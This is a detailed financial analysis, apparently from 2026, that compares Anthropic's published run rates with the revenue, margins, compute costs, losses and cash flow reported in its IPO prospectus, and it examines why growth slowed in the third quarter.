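Anthropic's run rate at the end of January has to be estimated. If it grew steadily from $9 billion at New Year to $14 billion on 12 February, it was about $12.4 billion on 31 January. Amodei's remark that Anthropic added $6 billion in February implies about $13 billion. Steady growth towards the $30 billion announced on 6 April would put the run rate at about $28 billion at the end of March, but it would be $30 billion if Anthropic based that announcement on March's sales.

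| Month | Run rate at the end of the month | Implied revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January | $12.4 billion to $13 billion | $1.03 billion to $1.08 billion |
| February | $19 billion | $1.49 billion |
| March | $28 billion to $30 billion | $2.33 billion to $2.50 billion |
| Total | | $4.85 billion to $5.07 billion |

The total is between about 2.5% and 7% more than the $4.73 billion Anthropic reported. Some of the difference could come from the estimated dates and some from subscriptions. If a customer buys a $200 monthly plan on 20 February, Anthropic may count the full $200 in February's subscription fees, but accounting rules spread the revenue over the days of service, most of which fall in March. When subscriptions are growing quickly, that would push the run rate above the revenue.

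An error of this size is far too small to support the critics' case. In March, the flyingpenguin blog argued that Anthropic's run rates were 25% to 35% too high, which would have put the quarter's revenue between $3.6 billion and $4.1 billion. The blog also suggested that Anthropic might be multiplying its best week by 52, but that conflicts with the published formula.

A steady $19 billion a year would give $4.75 billion a quarter. Anthropic's revenue was more than twice that in the second quarter and more than three times that in the third, so February was not a temporary peak.

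Based on the same accounts, Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to the end of February 2026 was roughly $7 billion. That is its 2025 revenue, less about $0.2 billion for the first two months of that year, plus about $2.5 billion for January and February 2026. The March run rate was nearly three times as much. Investors had just valued the company at $380 billion, which was about 20 times its run rate but more than 50 times its revenue over the past year.

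The $19 billion figure was, however, much too low as a guide to revenue over the following year. Revenue was roughly $2.3 billion in March, $11.56 billion from April to June and about $5.4 billion in July. Anthropic earned about $19 billion in those five months alone.

### The second and third quarters

The second quarter is harder to estimate because Anthropic announced in late May that its run rate had passed $47 billion earlier that month, without giving the date. Assuming steady growth between the published figures, revenue for the quarter would be about $12.8 billion if the run rate passed that level on 5 May, or $11.8 billion if it did so on 25 May. Anthropic reported $11.56 billion, so the estimate is 2% to 11% too high.

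For the third quarter there are two ways to do the sum. The first uses Ehsan's estimate of $71 billion for 30 September. Assuming that the run rate was $65 billion at the end of July and $68 billion at the end of August:

($65 billion + $68 billion + $71 billion) ÷ 12 = $17.0 billion

Anthropic's reported revenue was $16.96 billion. The match looks close, but Ehsan may have used the quarter's revenue to arrive at $71 billion, which would make it partly circular. The second way leaves out his estimate and assumes that the run rate grew steadily from $65 billion at the end of July to the $81 billion that Anthropic stated for 31 October. That gives run rates of about $70 billion at the end of August and $75 billion at the end of September, and revenue of $17.5 billion for the quarter, about 3% more than Anthropic reported.

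In all three quarters, the run rates imply slightly more revenue than Anthropic reported. The missing dates could account for most of the differences. But random errors would probably not all go the same way, so the internal data may show slightly more revenue than the accounts, perhaps because Anthropic later deducts refunds or credits. Taking about 3% off the published run rates would have brought the estimate close to the reported revenue in every quarter.

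A press report in September put Anthropic's run rate above $100 billion, far above what the revenue later reported supports. That rate implies about $8.3 billion a month. If Anthropic had earned that in September, only $8.6 billion of the third quarter's revenue would be left for July and August, or $4.3 billion a month. Yet the $65 billion run rate in July already implied $5.4 billion a month. Anthropic's own figure at the end of October was still $19 billion short of $100 billion. The report may have presented a projection for a later date as the current run rate.

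The $81 billion figure is harder to judge because no accounts yet cover October. Anthropic left it blank in the first two versions of the prospectus and filled it in nine days before its shares began trading. It is $13 billion higher than the third quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, but it is based on the 28 days from 4 to 31 October, while the quarter's midpoint was in mid-August.

Ehsan calculates that the run rate rose 14% in October alone. His September figure implies a rise of only about 9% over the previous two months, so either October was unusually strong or his September figure is too low. If the run rate instead grew steadily from July, it rose about 8% a month. Anthropic warned investors in the same document that growth in its run rate would slow, possibly sharply.

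Fourth-quarter revenue will show whether October was typical. If sales stay at October's pace, Anthropic will earn about $20.4 billion in the quarter and $53.7 billion in the year. Goldman Sachs' forecast implies about $19 billion for the quarter, so its analysts seem to expect average monthly sales for the quarter to be lower than October's. The Christmas holidays could explain a small part of that difference. A result well below $19 billion would suggest that Anthropic had published figures from an unusually good month just before its listing.

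### What Anthropic earned in 2025

Anthropic's prospectus rules out the figure of about $10 billion that some press accounts give for its 2025 revenue. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025. Third-quarter revenue was $1.38 billion, so Anthropic would have needed almost $7.5 billion in the last three months to reach $10 billion. That is a pace of $30 billion a year, which it did not reach until the following spring.

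The $10 billion is most likely the year-end run rate, which Amodei reportedly rounded up to nearly $10 billion at Davos. Actual revenue was a little under $4.6 billion. 董 (2026), in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, relays a Bloomberg report that compares this figure with a run rate of over $9 billion and treats the difference as a sign of how loose the measure is.

Rapid growth alone explains the gap, as it does for the finance chief's $5 billion. Had an accurate run rate grown at a constant percentage rate from $1 billion to $9 billion over the year, revenue would have been only about $3.6 billion. Revenue equal to half the closing run rate is, if anything, higher than that growth would produce.

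The quarterly figures agree with this. Third-quarter revenue of $1.38 billion works out to $5.5 billion a year, which fits a run rate that was $5 billion in July and still rising. If the run rate then rose from $7 billion in October to $9 billion in December, fourth-quarter revenue should have been about $2.0 billion, close to the $2.05 billion the accounts imply.

OpenAI has a similar gap. 董 reports that the company expected about $35 billion of revenue in 2026, half the run rate it was forecasting for the end of the year.

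Mixing run rate and revenue also distorts growth. Comparing the May run rate of $47 billion with the supposed 2025 revenue of $10 billion makes it look as though sales grew less than fivefold. The same run rate is ten times the true 2025 revenue, but that comparison is no better because it still divides a run rate by a year's revenue. When revenue is used for both periods, the second quarter of 2026 was almost 15 times as large as the second quarter of 2025, for which Morningstar gives $787 million.

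### Taking out the cloud companies' share

The accounts confirm that Anthropic's run rate was close to its revenue, as Anthropic defines revenue. Anthropic counts the full price of Claude as revenue when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells it, and the accounts don't settle OpenAI's complaint that this is too generous.

How much this matters depends on how much the cloud companies keep, which outsiders did not know in April. A draft of the prospectus that Reuters obtained in September made an estimate possible. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) reports that sales through Amazon and Google came to about $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47% of revenue, and that Reuters calculated Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million in distribution fees, roughly 16% of those sales.

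When a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and about $16 of selling costs. Under net reporting, it would record about $84 of revenue.

About 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the three cloud platforms in the first half of 2026. At that share, about $9.1 billion of the $19 billion March run rate would have come through the platforms, and they would have kept about $1.5 billion of it. Reporting revenue net of those fees would have lowered the run rate by about 8%, to $17.5 billion. The fee rate used here is from 2025 and does not include Microsoft, so the last column below shows the result if the platforms kept nearly twice as much.

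| Date | Reported run rate | Net, if platforms keep 16% | Net, if platforms keep 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2026 | $19 billion | $17.5 billion | $16.3 billion |
| 6 April 2026 | $30 billion | $27.7 billion | $25.7 billion |
| 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | $74.7 billion | $69.3 billion |

The method has hardly affected Anthropic's reported growth in 2026, because the platforms' share of sales was almost the same as in 2025. At a fee of 16%, the shift towards cloud platforms in 2025 exaggerated that year's growth by only about 3%.

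OpenAI's claim that Anthropic had inflated its April run rate by $8 billion now looks badly wrong, since the likely overstatement was about $2.3 billion. After subtracting the fees that Reuters calculated, Anthropic's net figure would have been almost $28 billion, well above the roughly $24 billion that Gizmodo gave for OpenAI. The platforms would have had to keep about 40% of each sale for the two companies' figures to be equal.

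OpenAI could have made a better argument by adjusting its own figure. Semafor reported that gross reporting could have added $8 billion to it, which would have let OpenAI claim as much as $32 billion or $33 billion in April, more than Anthropic's $30 billion. So Anthropic was ahead if both companies reported net, and OpenAI may have been ahead if both reported gross, the reverse of the account in OpenAI's staff memo.

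The same thing happened on a larger scale in September, when Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's run rate was $70 billion. Mills (2026) later explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that this figure came from information prepared for investors who wanted a number comparable to Anthropic's, and that OpenAI's run rate by its usual method was $50 billion. Technology shares fell on 8 October, the day of her report, partly because investors had lowered their estimates of OpenAI's sales, according to 董.

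In gross terms, OpenAI's run rate of $70 billion was about level with Anthropic's estimated $71 billion at the end of September. In net terms, Anthropic's would have been about $65 billion, $15 billion more than OpenAI's. Switching from gross to net lowers OpenAI's run rate by nearly 30% but Anthropic's by only about 8%, because OpenAI's partners keep a far larger share of each sale.

董 reports that investors who tried to convert the two companies' figures before the prospectus came out concluded that they did not have enough information. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, thought either method was acceptable if a company used it consistently and explained it clearly. He considered the argument over run rates a distraction from the more basic question of how much the two companies would have to sell to cover their spending and justify valuations of more than $1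 trillion.

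## Does Anthropic earn more than its computing costs?

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure. In the same period of 2025, compute spending exceeded revenue, at $4.4 billion against $2.5 billion, according to Sacra. The compute figures cover both training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs the finished model for users. They leave out staff, the cloud platforms' fees and all other costs. With those included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

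So Anthropic now earns far more than its computing costs, and whether it makes a profit depends on which other costs count.

### Where each $100 of revenue goes

Anthropic's income statement groups costs by type, mainly compute and people, but a footnote groups them by purpose. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1, Part 2*, converts the footnote's figures into costs per $100 of revenue, a calculation he credits to the investment manager Ram Ahluwalia.

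| Cost per $100 of revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers ("cost of revenue") | $88 | $15 |
| Research and development | $159 | $60 |
| Sales, marketing and administration | $37 | $29 |
| Total | $284 | $104 |

Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of revenue, rose from about 12% to about 85% in a year. Kahn reported that the cost of revenue rose 135% to $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while revenue grew fourteenfold.

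Few outsiders expected a margin that high. PitchBook (2026) had estimated about 44% for the second quarter from what it knew of Anthropic's compute. That was too low even by a strict definition of margin, because Anthropic kept 52% of its revenue that quarter after paying for all its compute, including training. Some people took the news as evidence against the skeptics, as in Palazzolo's newsletter *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

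Still, as Parekh points out, the 85% gross margin overstates how much Anthropic earns beyond its computing costs. Cost of revenue includes only the compute that serves paying customers. Anthropic counts training as research, and it puts both the compute for free users and the cloud platforms' fees under sales and marketing. Parekh writes that some analysts put a fuller gross margin in the low 60s. Subtracting all sales and marketing gives about 62%, but that category also includes salespeople and advertising, which have nothing to do with running Claude, so the analysts' estimate is probably close to the lowest defensible figure.

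It's harder to say why the cost of serving customers fell so much relative to sales. Anthropic may have needed less compute for each token, charged more for each unit of compute, or used capacity that had been partly idle. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain that the prospectus omits the numbers needed to distinguish these causes: the number of tokens processed, and the revenue and cost per token. They note that American oil and gas producers have to report the equivalent figures for each barrel.

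### Compute for customers and compute for research

The footnote also allows a rough split of compute between serving users and building models. Compute and infrastructure expense totaled $8.9 billion in the first half, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At most $2.4 billion of that, or 27%, went to serving paying customers. The rest, at least $6.5 billion, went mainly to free users and research.

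Free users can't account for most of it. Sales and marketing cost about $3.7 billion. Roughly $1.25 billion of that went to cloud platforms' fees if the platforms kept 16% of each sale, as Reuters calculated for 2025, which leaves at most about $2.5 billion for free users. Research and training therefore used at least $4 billion of compute, about 45% of the total, and perhaps as much as 73%.

Anthropic's $9.7 billion research and development budget must include researchers' pay and other costs, because it is more than the company spent on compute for all purposes. Kahn described the whole budget as computing and infrastructure.

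### Profitable customers and an unprofitable company

A company that earns $85 on every $100 of sales can still lose money because it pays for its next product out of the sales of its current one. Suppose an AI company spends $1 billion in its first year training a model. In the second year, customers pay $4 billion to use the model, and serving them costs $1 billion. The model makes a profit of $2 billion over its life. But the company also spends $5 billion in the second year training a successor, so it reports a $2 billion loss for that year.

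Anthropic seemed to be a milder case in the first half of 2026. For every $100 of revenue, it had about $56 left after the costs of serving customers, selling and administration, and it spent $60 on research and development. Ahluwalia found this encouraging because a slightly smaller research budget would have produced an operating profit.

Anthropic may not be able to cut research, however. Zitron objected that a company that must keep training models to stay in business should treat training as a running cost. The release schedule supports him. Opus 4.5, the model most likely to have set off the winter's growth, was Anthropic's best for about ten weeks before Opus 4.6 replaced it, and Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 all followed within a year. A model therefore has little time to earn back its training cost while it is Anthropic's best, although Anthropic may not pay the full cost of a new model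 every two months, since new versions may reuse much of the work behind earlier ones.

In the example, the $5 billion is a sound investment only if the successor sells well enough. Research spending that only keeps customers from leaving is closer to maintenance, and investors should subtract it before calling the business profitable. Anthropic's accounts give one total for research, and dividing it this way would require guessing how long customers would stay with an ageing model.

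### The first three quarters of 2026

The operating result switched between profit and loss twice in nine months. The first-quarter loss in the table is the half-year loss of $693 million plus the second quarter's profit. The compute figures for the first two quarters come from splitting the half-year total using Strauss and O'Reilly's growth rate of 64%.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
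|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.39 billion | $5.56 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | −$1.67 billion | $974 million | −$567 million |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that leases its aircraft. Anthropic contracts for most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it pays for the capacity whether or not customers use it. When sales jump, most of the extra revenue is profit. In the second quarter, for example, revenue grew by $6.8 billion and compute costs by only $2.2 billion, or about 32 cents for each extra dollar of sales.

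The second-quarter profit was also well above the $559 million forecast that leaked in May. Zitron had suspected that a temporary discount from SpaceX accounted for all of the forecast profit. To account for all of the actual profit, the discount would need to have averaged about 39% of the normal fee over May and June, compared with 22% for the forecast profit.

Anthropic's compute costs rose to 58% of revenue in the third quarter, Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion and compute costs by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. According to Kahn, Anthropic had been saying that it earned more than two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute. That was true in the second quarter, when it earned $2.08, but in the third quarter it earned $1.72.

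### Why the third quarter fell back

Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute it bought under short-term commitments. This compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, according to the amended prospectus, as quoted by Rijo. The other cause Anthropic named was a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with its own shares.

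Short-term purchases made up just over half of the quarter's compute bill. The remaining $4.9 billion, spent under long-term contracts, was less than Anthropic's total compute spending in the second quarter. So unless long-term spending fell between the two quarters, Anthropic must also have bought at least $0.7 billion of short-term compute in the second quarter.

"Significantly more" is vague about the size of the premium. If the short-term compute cost 13% more than the same compute would have cost under long-term contracts, buying it at the long-term price would have eliminated the operating loss. If the premium was about 16%, the saving would have kept the adjusted margin at 19%. Scarce capacity bought at short notice could easily cost that much extra.

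The premium would have to be much larger, around 50%, to explain the whole rise in compute's share of revenue. At that level, the quantity of compute Anthropic used would have grown by roughly 47%, in line with its sales. If the premium was smaller, Anthropic was also using more compute for each dollar of revenue, perhaps because it was training larger models or had bought capacity for customers who didn't come. Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter because rival models had improved and users disliked several versions of Opus, which would fit the explanation that it had bought too much capacity.

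*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity as its long-term contracts take effect. That should help the margin if demand keeps pace, but Anthropic can't soon stop paying for most of the long-term capacity, as it can with short-term compute.

### What the adjusted margin leaves out

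Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than in the second. The adjusted figures exclude stock-based pay and non-cash charitable charges. The 15% adjusted margin in the amended prospectus was a little better than expected. Before the accounts came out, Mowshowitz had cited a margin of 11% from a Bloomberg report.

Over the nine months, the adjusted profit was about $4.2 billion and the operating loss was $1.3 billion. The costs excluded from the adjusted profit therefore total about $5.4 billion, or 16% of revenue.

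Excluding the donation charge is fairly easy to defend when measuring business performance, because the charge depends on when employees choose to give. But the shares still dilute other shareholders' stakes, and a matching program can produce another such charge.

Stock-based pay is different because employees receive it in return for their work. Apart from the $2.0 billion donation charge, the third quarter's exclusions were about $1.1 billion, presumably most or all of it stock-based pay. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Nolan, so this averages around $200,000 per employee for the quarter. If Anthropic stopped granting shares, it would have to pay much more in cash or lose many of the people who build its models.

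The recorded expense may also understate the cost to shareholders. Under American accounting rules, companies generally value a share award on the day they grant it, and Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. Shares that an employee received in February may therefore have been worth about two and a half times their recorded value by May.

The most informative measure of third-quarter profit probably counts stock-based pay as an expense and excludes the donations. On that basis, profit was about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. The second quarter's operating margin was also 8%, though that figure may include charitable charges. By this measure, Anthropic made a small operating profit in both quarters, and the third quarter was less of a reversal than headlines about a return to losses implied.

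### The net loss of $80.7 billion

Anthropic's headline loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. About $72.4 billion of it came from a rise in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares.

For example, an investor might lend a company $100 through a note that will convert into 10 shares, at a time when each share is worth $10. A new funding round then values the shares at $25 each. The company now owes the investor shares worth $250, so it raises the debt in its books from $100 to $250 and records the $150 difference as a loss, even though it hasn't paid anyone. When the note converts, the company issues the 10 shares, removes the $250 debt from its books and adds $250 to shareholders' equity.

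If the company had sold the investor 10 shares for $100 at the start, it would have recorded no loss. The existing shareholders would have ended up in the same position, owning a smaller part of a more valuable company. They do bear a real cost, because the investor paid $10 each for shares that later sold for $25, but so does anyone who sells shares before the price goes up.

The two-and-a-half-fold increase in the example matches the rise in Anthropic's valuation between its February and May funding rounds. A fall in the valuation would have produced an equally misleading gain in the accounts. Once notes convert into shares, they produce no further charges of this kind. Mowshowitz considers the notes already converted in practice.

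Removing the $72.4 billion leaves a loss of about $8.4 billion. Parekh explains that this still includes an $8.8 billion loss from revaluing agreements to buy such notes, so it is not the underlying loss, though it is sometimes taken for it. Without either item, Anthropic would have made a profit of roughly half a billion dollars in the half-year, because interest on its cash exceeded its operating loss.

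The charges continued in the third quarter, making up $21.9 billion of a $23.3 billion net loss. The net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, compared with $25.1 billion in the same period of 2025, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

The large headline figures misled some readers before the full accounts came out. In September, *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026) quoted a Reuters report of a $42 billion net loss for 2025. Without the note charge, the loss was $7.7 billion. Gruber also called anyone who believed Anthropic was now profitable crazy, and predicted that the company would not make such claims in writing. Four weeks later, Anthropic reported a quarterly operating profit in its prospectus, although the profit didn't last into the next quarter.

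### What the cash flow adds

Operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the first half of 2025. By the end of September the total for the year was $6.6 billion, so the third quarter added about $2.7 billion despite its operating loss.

Costs paid in shares and interest income explain the gap between the cash and the operating result. Anthropic pays for stock awards and matched donations in shares, and adding those costs back gives the adjusted profit of $4.2 billion. It also earned $2.4 billion of interest on its cash and investments, which US accounting rules count as operating cash flow. The adjusted profit and the interest add up to $6.6 billion.

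More than a third of the operating cash flow was therefore interest on money that came mostly from investors. Even without that interest, customers were paying enough to cover Anthropic's day-to-day cash costs, including compute for training.

Tully was surprised to find that only $482 million of that cash went on capital spending in the first half, leaving free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Anthropic could spend so little because it mostly rented compute as a service. It has begun to lease chips directly instead, and Strauss and O'Reilly explain that companies account for these leases more like investments in equipment. Later profits and cash flows may therefore not be directly comparable with those of 2026.

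Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's cash shows it is profitable and has spent very little. By the end of June it had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion. That is good evidence that investors' money has not been subsidizing customers' tokens on a huge scale. It is weaker evidence of profit, because paying employees in shares dilutes investors' stakes without reducing the company's cash.

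### Does Anthropic sell Claude below cost?

The critics had a good case about 2025. Zitron's revenue estimate for the first nine months almost exactly matched the figure in the prospectus, and Anthropic's total spending on compute was well above the Amazon bill he reported. Even by Anthropic's narrow definition of the cost, serving customers took $88 of every $100 they paid in the first half of the year. Including free users and the cloud platforms' fees could well have pushed that cost above $100.

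In 2026 the claim no longer holds for metered use. Customers who pay by usage brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months, $7.5 billion more than Anthropic spent on all its compute. The difference would also cover the cloud platforms' fees, about $2.5 billion at the 2025 rate. This comparison doesn't depend on how Anthropic divides its chips between customers and research.

Subscriptions as a whole also seem to have covered their cost. They brought in $3.22 billion in the first half of 2026, while the cost of revenue for all paying customers, including metered ones, was $2.4 billion. Subscriptions can't have lost money in total unless Anthropic counted a large part of the cost of serving subscribers as research. That is possible, because the same chips can serve customers during the day and train models at night, and the interim figures are unaudited.

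Individual subscribers can still be unprofitable. Zitron's estimate that the heaviest users of the $20 plan cost Anthropic $101 a month relied on the 38% gross margin reported at the time. If serving customers costs about 15% of the price, as it did on average in the first half, the same tokens would cost about $24. One of the heaviest users of the $200 plan, using $2,700 of tokens, would cost about $390, nearly twice what they pay. A developer who uses $126 of tokens a month, the average in Anthropic's documentation, would cost about $18.

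These figures are rough because the cost of a token varies by model and many customers pay less than the list price. Anthropic's losses on its heaviest subscribers depend on how many come close to their usage limits, which revenue totals don't measure. As agents take on longer jobs, more subscribers may reach those limits while paying the same fee.

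## Will customers keep paying?

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. The dollar increase in quarterly revenue also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Customers may have been on vacation or begun to economize. The difference matters because customers who pay by the token can cut their spending immediately.

Some observers thought sales had almost stopped growing after July. In *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) took a leaked third-quarter revenue figure of $16.8 billion and subtracted about $5.4 billion for July, based on that month's $65 billion run rate. The remainder implies that sales grew only roughly 3% a month in August and September. This method is fragile because it subtracts a run-rate figure from recognized revenue, and Anthropic's run rates have tended to be about 3% higher than its revenue. Lowering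 July's figure by 3% and replacing the leaked revenue with the final $16.96 billion raises the growth estimate to about 7% a month.

A gradual slowdown that began in the spring fits the figures better than a sudden stop in August. If the run rate passed $47 billion in mid-May, it had been growing by at least 35% a month until then. Growth slowed to about 14% a month through the end of July and about 8% a month over the next three months. Explanations that apply only to August or September can therefore account for only part of the slowdown.

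### What slowed the growth

Summer vacations probably had some effect. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) and Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, found that businesses' token use drops sharply at weekends, much like their overall card spending. If most use still depends on someone being at work, it should also fall when people go on vacation.

AI spending by Ramp's heaviest spenders dipped in August and then recovered. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that the median firm in the top 1% spent $9,873 per employee on AI in July, 13% less in August and $9,568 in September. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) puts the October figure at about $10,200. The dip looks more like the effect of vacations than of price cuts, since prices did not go back up when spending did. However, the group is small and its spending varies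 a lot from month to month.

An August slowdown was probably too small to explain all of the third quarter's smaller revenue gain. Anthropic would have needed about $1.4 billion more revenue, or 8% of the quarter's total, to match the second quarter's dollar gain. SaaStr notes that spending fell about 20% for two weeks over the December holidays, which would reduce a quarter's revenue by only 3%. The August slowdown would have had to reduce revenue by two and a half times as much to account for the shortfall.

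Anthropic estimated that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, Nolan reported. Adding that back raises the quarter's growth from 47% to 52%. The price cuts therefore account for about two-fifths of the $1.4 billion shortfall, but very little of the fall in growth from 144% to 47%.

A price cut need not reduce revenue if customers respond by using more:

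extra usage needed to keep revenue level = 1 ÷ (1 − price cut) − 1

Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported from Ramp's data that the effective price firms pay for tokens had fallen 41% between March and early September. Customers would have had to use 69% more tokens to keep their spending unchanged. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that chip rents rose this year while token prices fell, so AI companies were not simply passing on savings from cheaper chips. More efficient models and competition are likelier reasons for the lower token prices.

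The price cuts may have had their biggest effect after the third quarter. *Anthropic缓存降价拖累增速 企业份额反超OpenAI* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports an unnamed broker's estimate that cuts from September reduced Anthropic's annualized revenue by almost $40 billion. That would be over $3 billion a month, which is hard to reconcile with $600 million for the quarter unless the cuts came at the very end of September. The broker also estimated that token use in October ran at 1.5 to 1.8 times the third-quarter average. Anthropic's October run rate was only about 1.2 times the third quarter's pace, so if the broker is right, the average token brought in 20% to 34% less revenue. The broker thought Anthropic had deliberately accepted lower prices to gain volume. However, the $40 billion estimate assumes that customers would have used just as many tokens at the old prices.

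Anthropic also had stronger competition. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's Astra was impressive and wrote that people disliked three versions of Opus in a row: 4.7, 4.8 and 5. He also mentioned the data-retention terms on Fable, a more expensive Anthropic model for long and difficult work. Such terms can matter a great deal to a bank or hospital that has promised to keep its records private, but it is unknown how many customers they put off.

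OpenAI's sales support the idea that Anthropic lost ground. OpenAI's run rate, calculated by its usual method, rose from about $40 billion in August to $50 billion in September, while Anthropic's rose from $65 billion at the end of July to an estimated $71 billion two months later. The dates don't match exactly. A general summer lull should have hurt both companies, though OpenAI less, because it sells more to consumers. In September the share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI also rose by 1.1 percentage points, while the share paying Anthropic rose by a quarter of a point.

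Blodget suggested that growth may have slowed because Anthropic couldn't meet demand. But its spending on compute rose 77% in the third quarter, much faster than sales. Compute was also scarce in the spring, when growth was faster, so a shortage is a poor explanation for the slowdown unless most of the extra spending went on higher prices for short-term capacity.

Anthropic's run rate rose by between 8% and 14% in October, yet Kharazian found that Ramp's customers increased their token spending with Anthropic by only 0.5% that month, compared with 2.1% for OpenAI. Ramp covers American businesses, many of them startups, and largely misses purchases through cloud platforms. The growth may have come from large companies and foreign customers outside Ramp's data. If so, the stall among Ramp's heaviest spenders is a less reliable guide to Anthropic's revenue than it looks.

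"We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time," Anthropic wrote in the prospectus, as Kahn reported. Lawyers put warnings like this in almost every prospectus, but this one would be justified anyway, because four more quarters of 144% growth would have taken Anthropic's revenue above $400 billion a quarter by the middle of 2027.

### The largest customers

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $8.3 billion. Sacra adds that other customers provided 79% of third-quarter revenue, which leaves 21%, or about $3.6 billion, from the top five. By subtraction, the top five spent about $4.7 billion in the first half, or 29% of revenue for that period.

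If their share was the same in both of the first two quarters, the five spent about $3.4 billion in the second quarter and about 6% more in the third, while other customers' spending rose by more than 60%. The 6% is rough because the percentages are rounded and the five may not be exactly the same companies in each period. Still, much of the slowdown seems to have come from the five.

Anthropic's revenue is becoming less concentrated, which is good for the company. Rijo reported that by September about 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over the previous twelve months, and more than 1,900 had spent over $1 million. According to Sacra, the 11,900 customers above $100,000 brought in 74% of revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers brought in the other 26%.

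Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from companies on Ramp, and that most of this 1% are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. If venture investors became more cautious, many of these firms would have to cut spending at the same time.

Small customers could not easily make up the difference. The median firm on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October. SaaStr calculated from September's figures that it would take about 600 median firms to replace the spending of one top-1% firm of the same size. AI still has plenty of room to spread, since Ramp's customers are ahead of the country as a whole. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's September adoption rate of 55.9% with a representative US Census survey from the spring, in which 19.8% of businesses had used AI in the previous two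 weeks. But new customers spending $16 per employee would add little revenue unless they later spent much more.

### How easily customers can leave

Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. To change this, Anthropic has offered cheaper tokens to companies that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend they cannot cancel. The value of services that customers had contracted for but Anthropic had not yet delivered rose from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion in September.

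The $13.8 billion under contract equals about two months of sales at October's pace, and some of it covers later years. The contracted total grew 28% in the third quarter while revenue grew 47%, so a smaller share of the business was under contract at the end of the quarter than at the start. Buyers have a good reason to avoid long commitments. Michael Levine, finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, said in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space" because a rival might overtake everyone else.

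Customers can also be tied to a product without a contract. PitchBook argued in June that companies had built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software and to demonstrate compliance. Replacing it would mean redoing that work, even if a rival's model scored better. This is a plausible reason for a bank to stay, but less persuasive for the many companies that already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacra describes companies moving work between the two as new models come out.

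Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900% doesn't prove that customers will keep paying either. It compares customers' spending with a year earlier, when most of them had barely started using agents. A customer that increased its spending tenfold by June and then cut it by a tenth would still have a retention rate of 900%.

Anthropic's expansion into finished products brings in new customers but also gives companies that build on Claude a reason to buy elsewhere. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product, Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. The code editor Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

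Moonshot's model is open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained model for other companies to run and modify. Landymore reported that high bills had led many businesses to set tighter spending limits or use cheaper Chinese models for some of their work. Open-weight models can hurt Anthropic even if its customers don't switch. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argued that these models set the price without needing to win market share, because every buyer can cite them when asking for a discount. One of his examples was Meta's Muse Spark Open, which runs on two desktop computers.

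There is less evidence that customers are abandoning expensive models altogether. The leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5% of spending in Kharazian's October data, up from 67.7% the month before. Share of spending is the relevant measure for revenue, though it understates any shift of work to cheaper models, which can process far more tokens for the same money.

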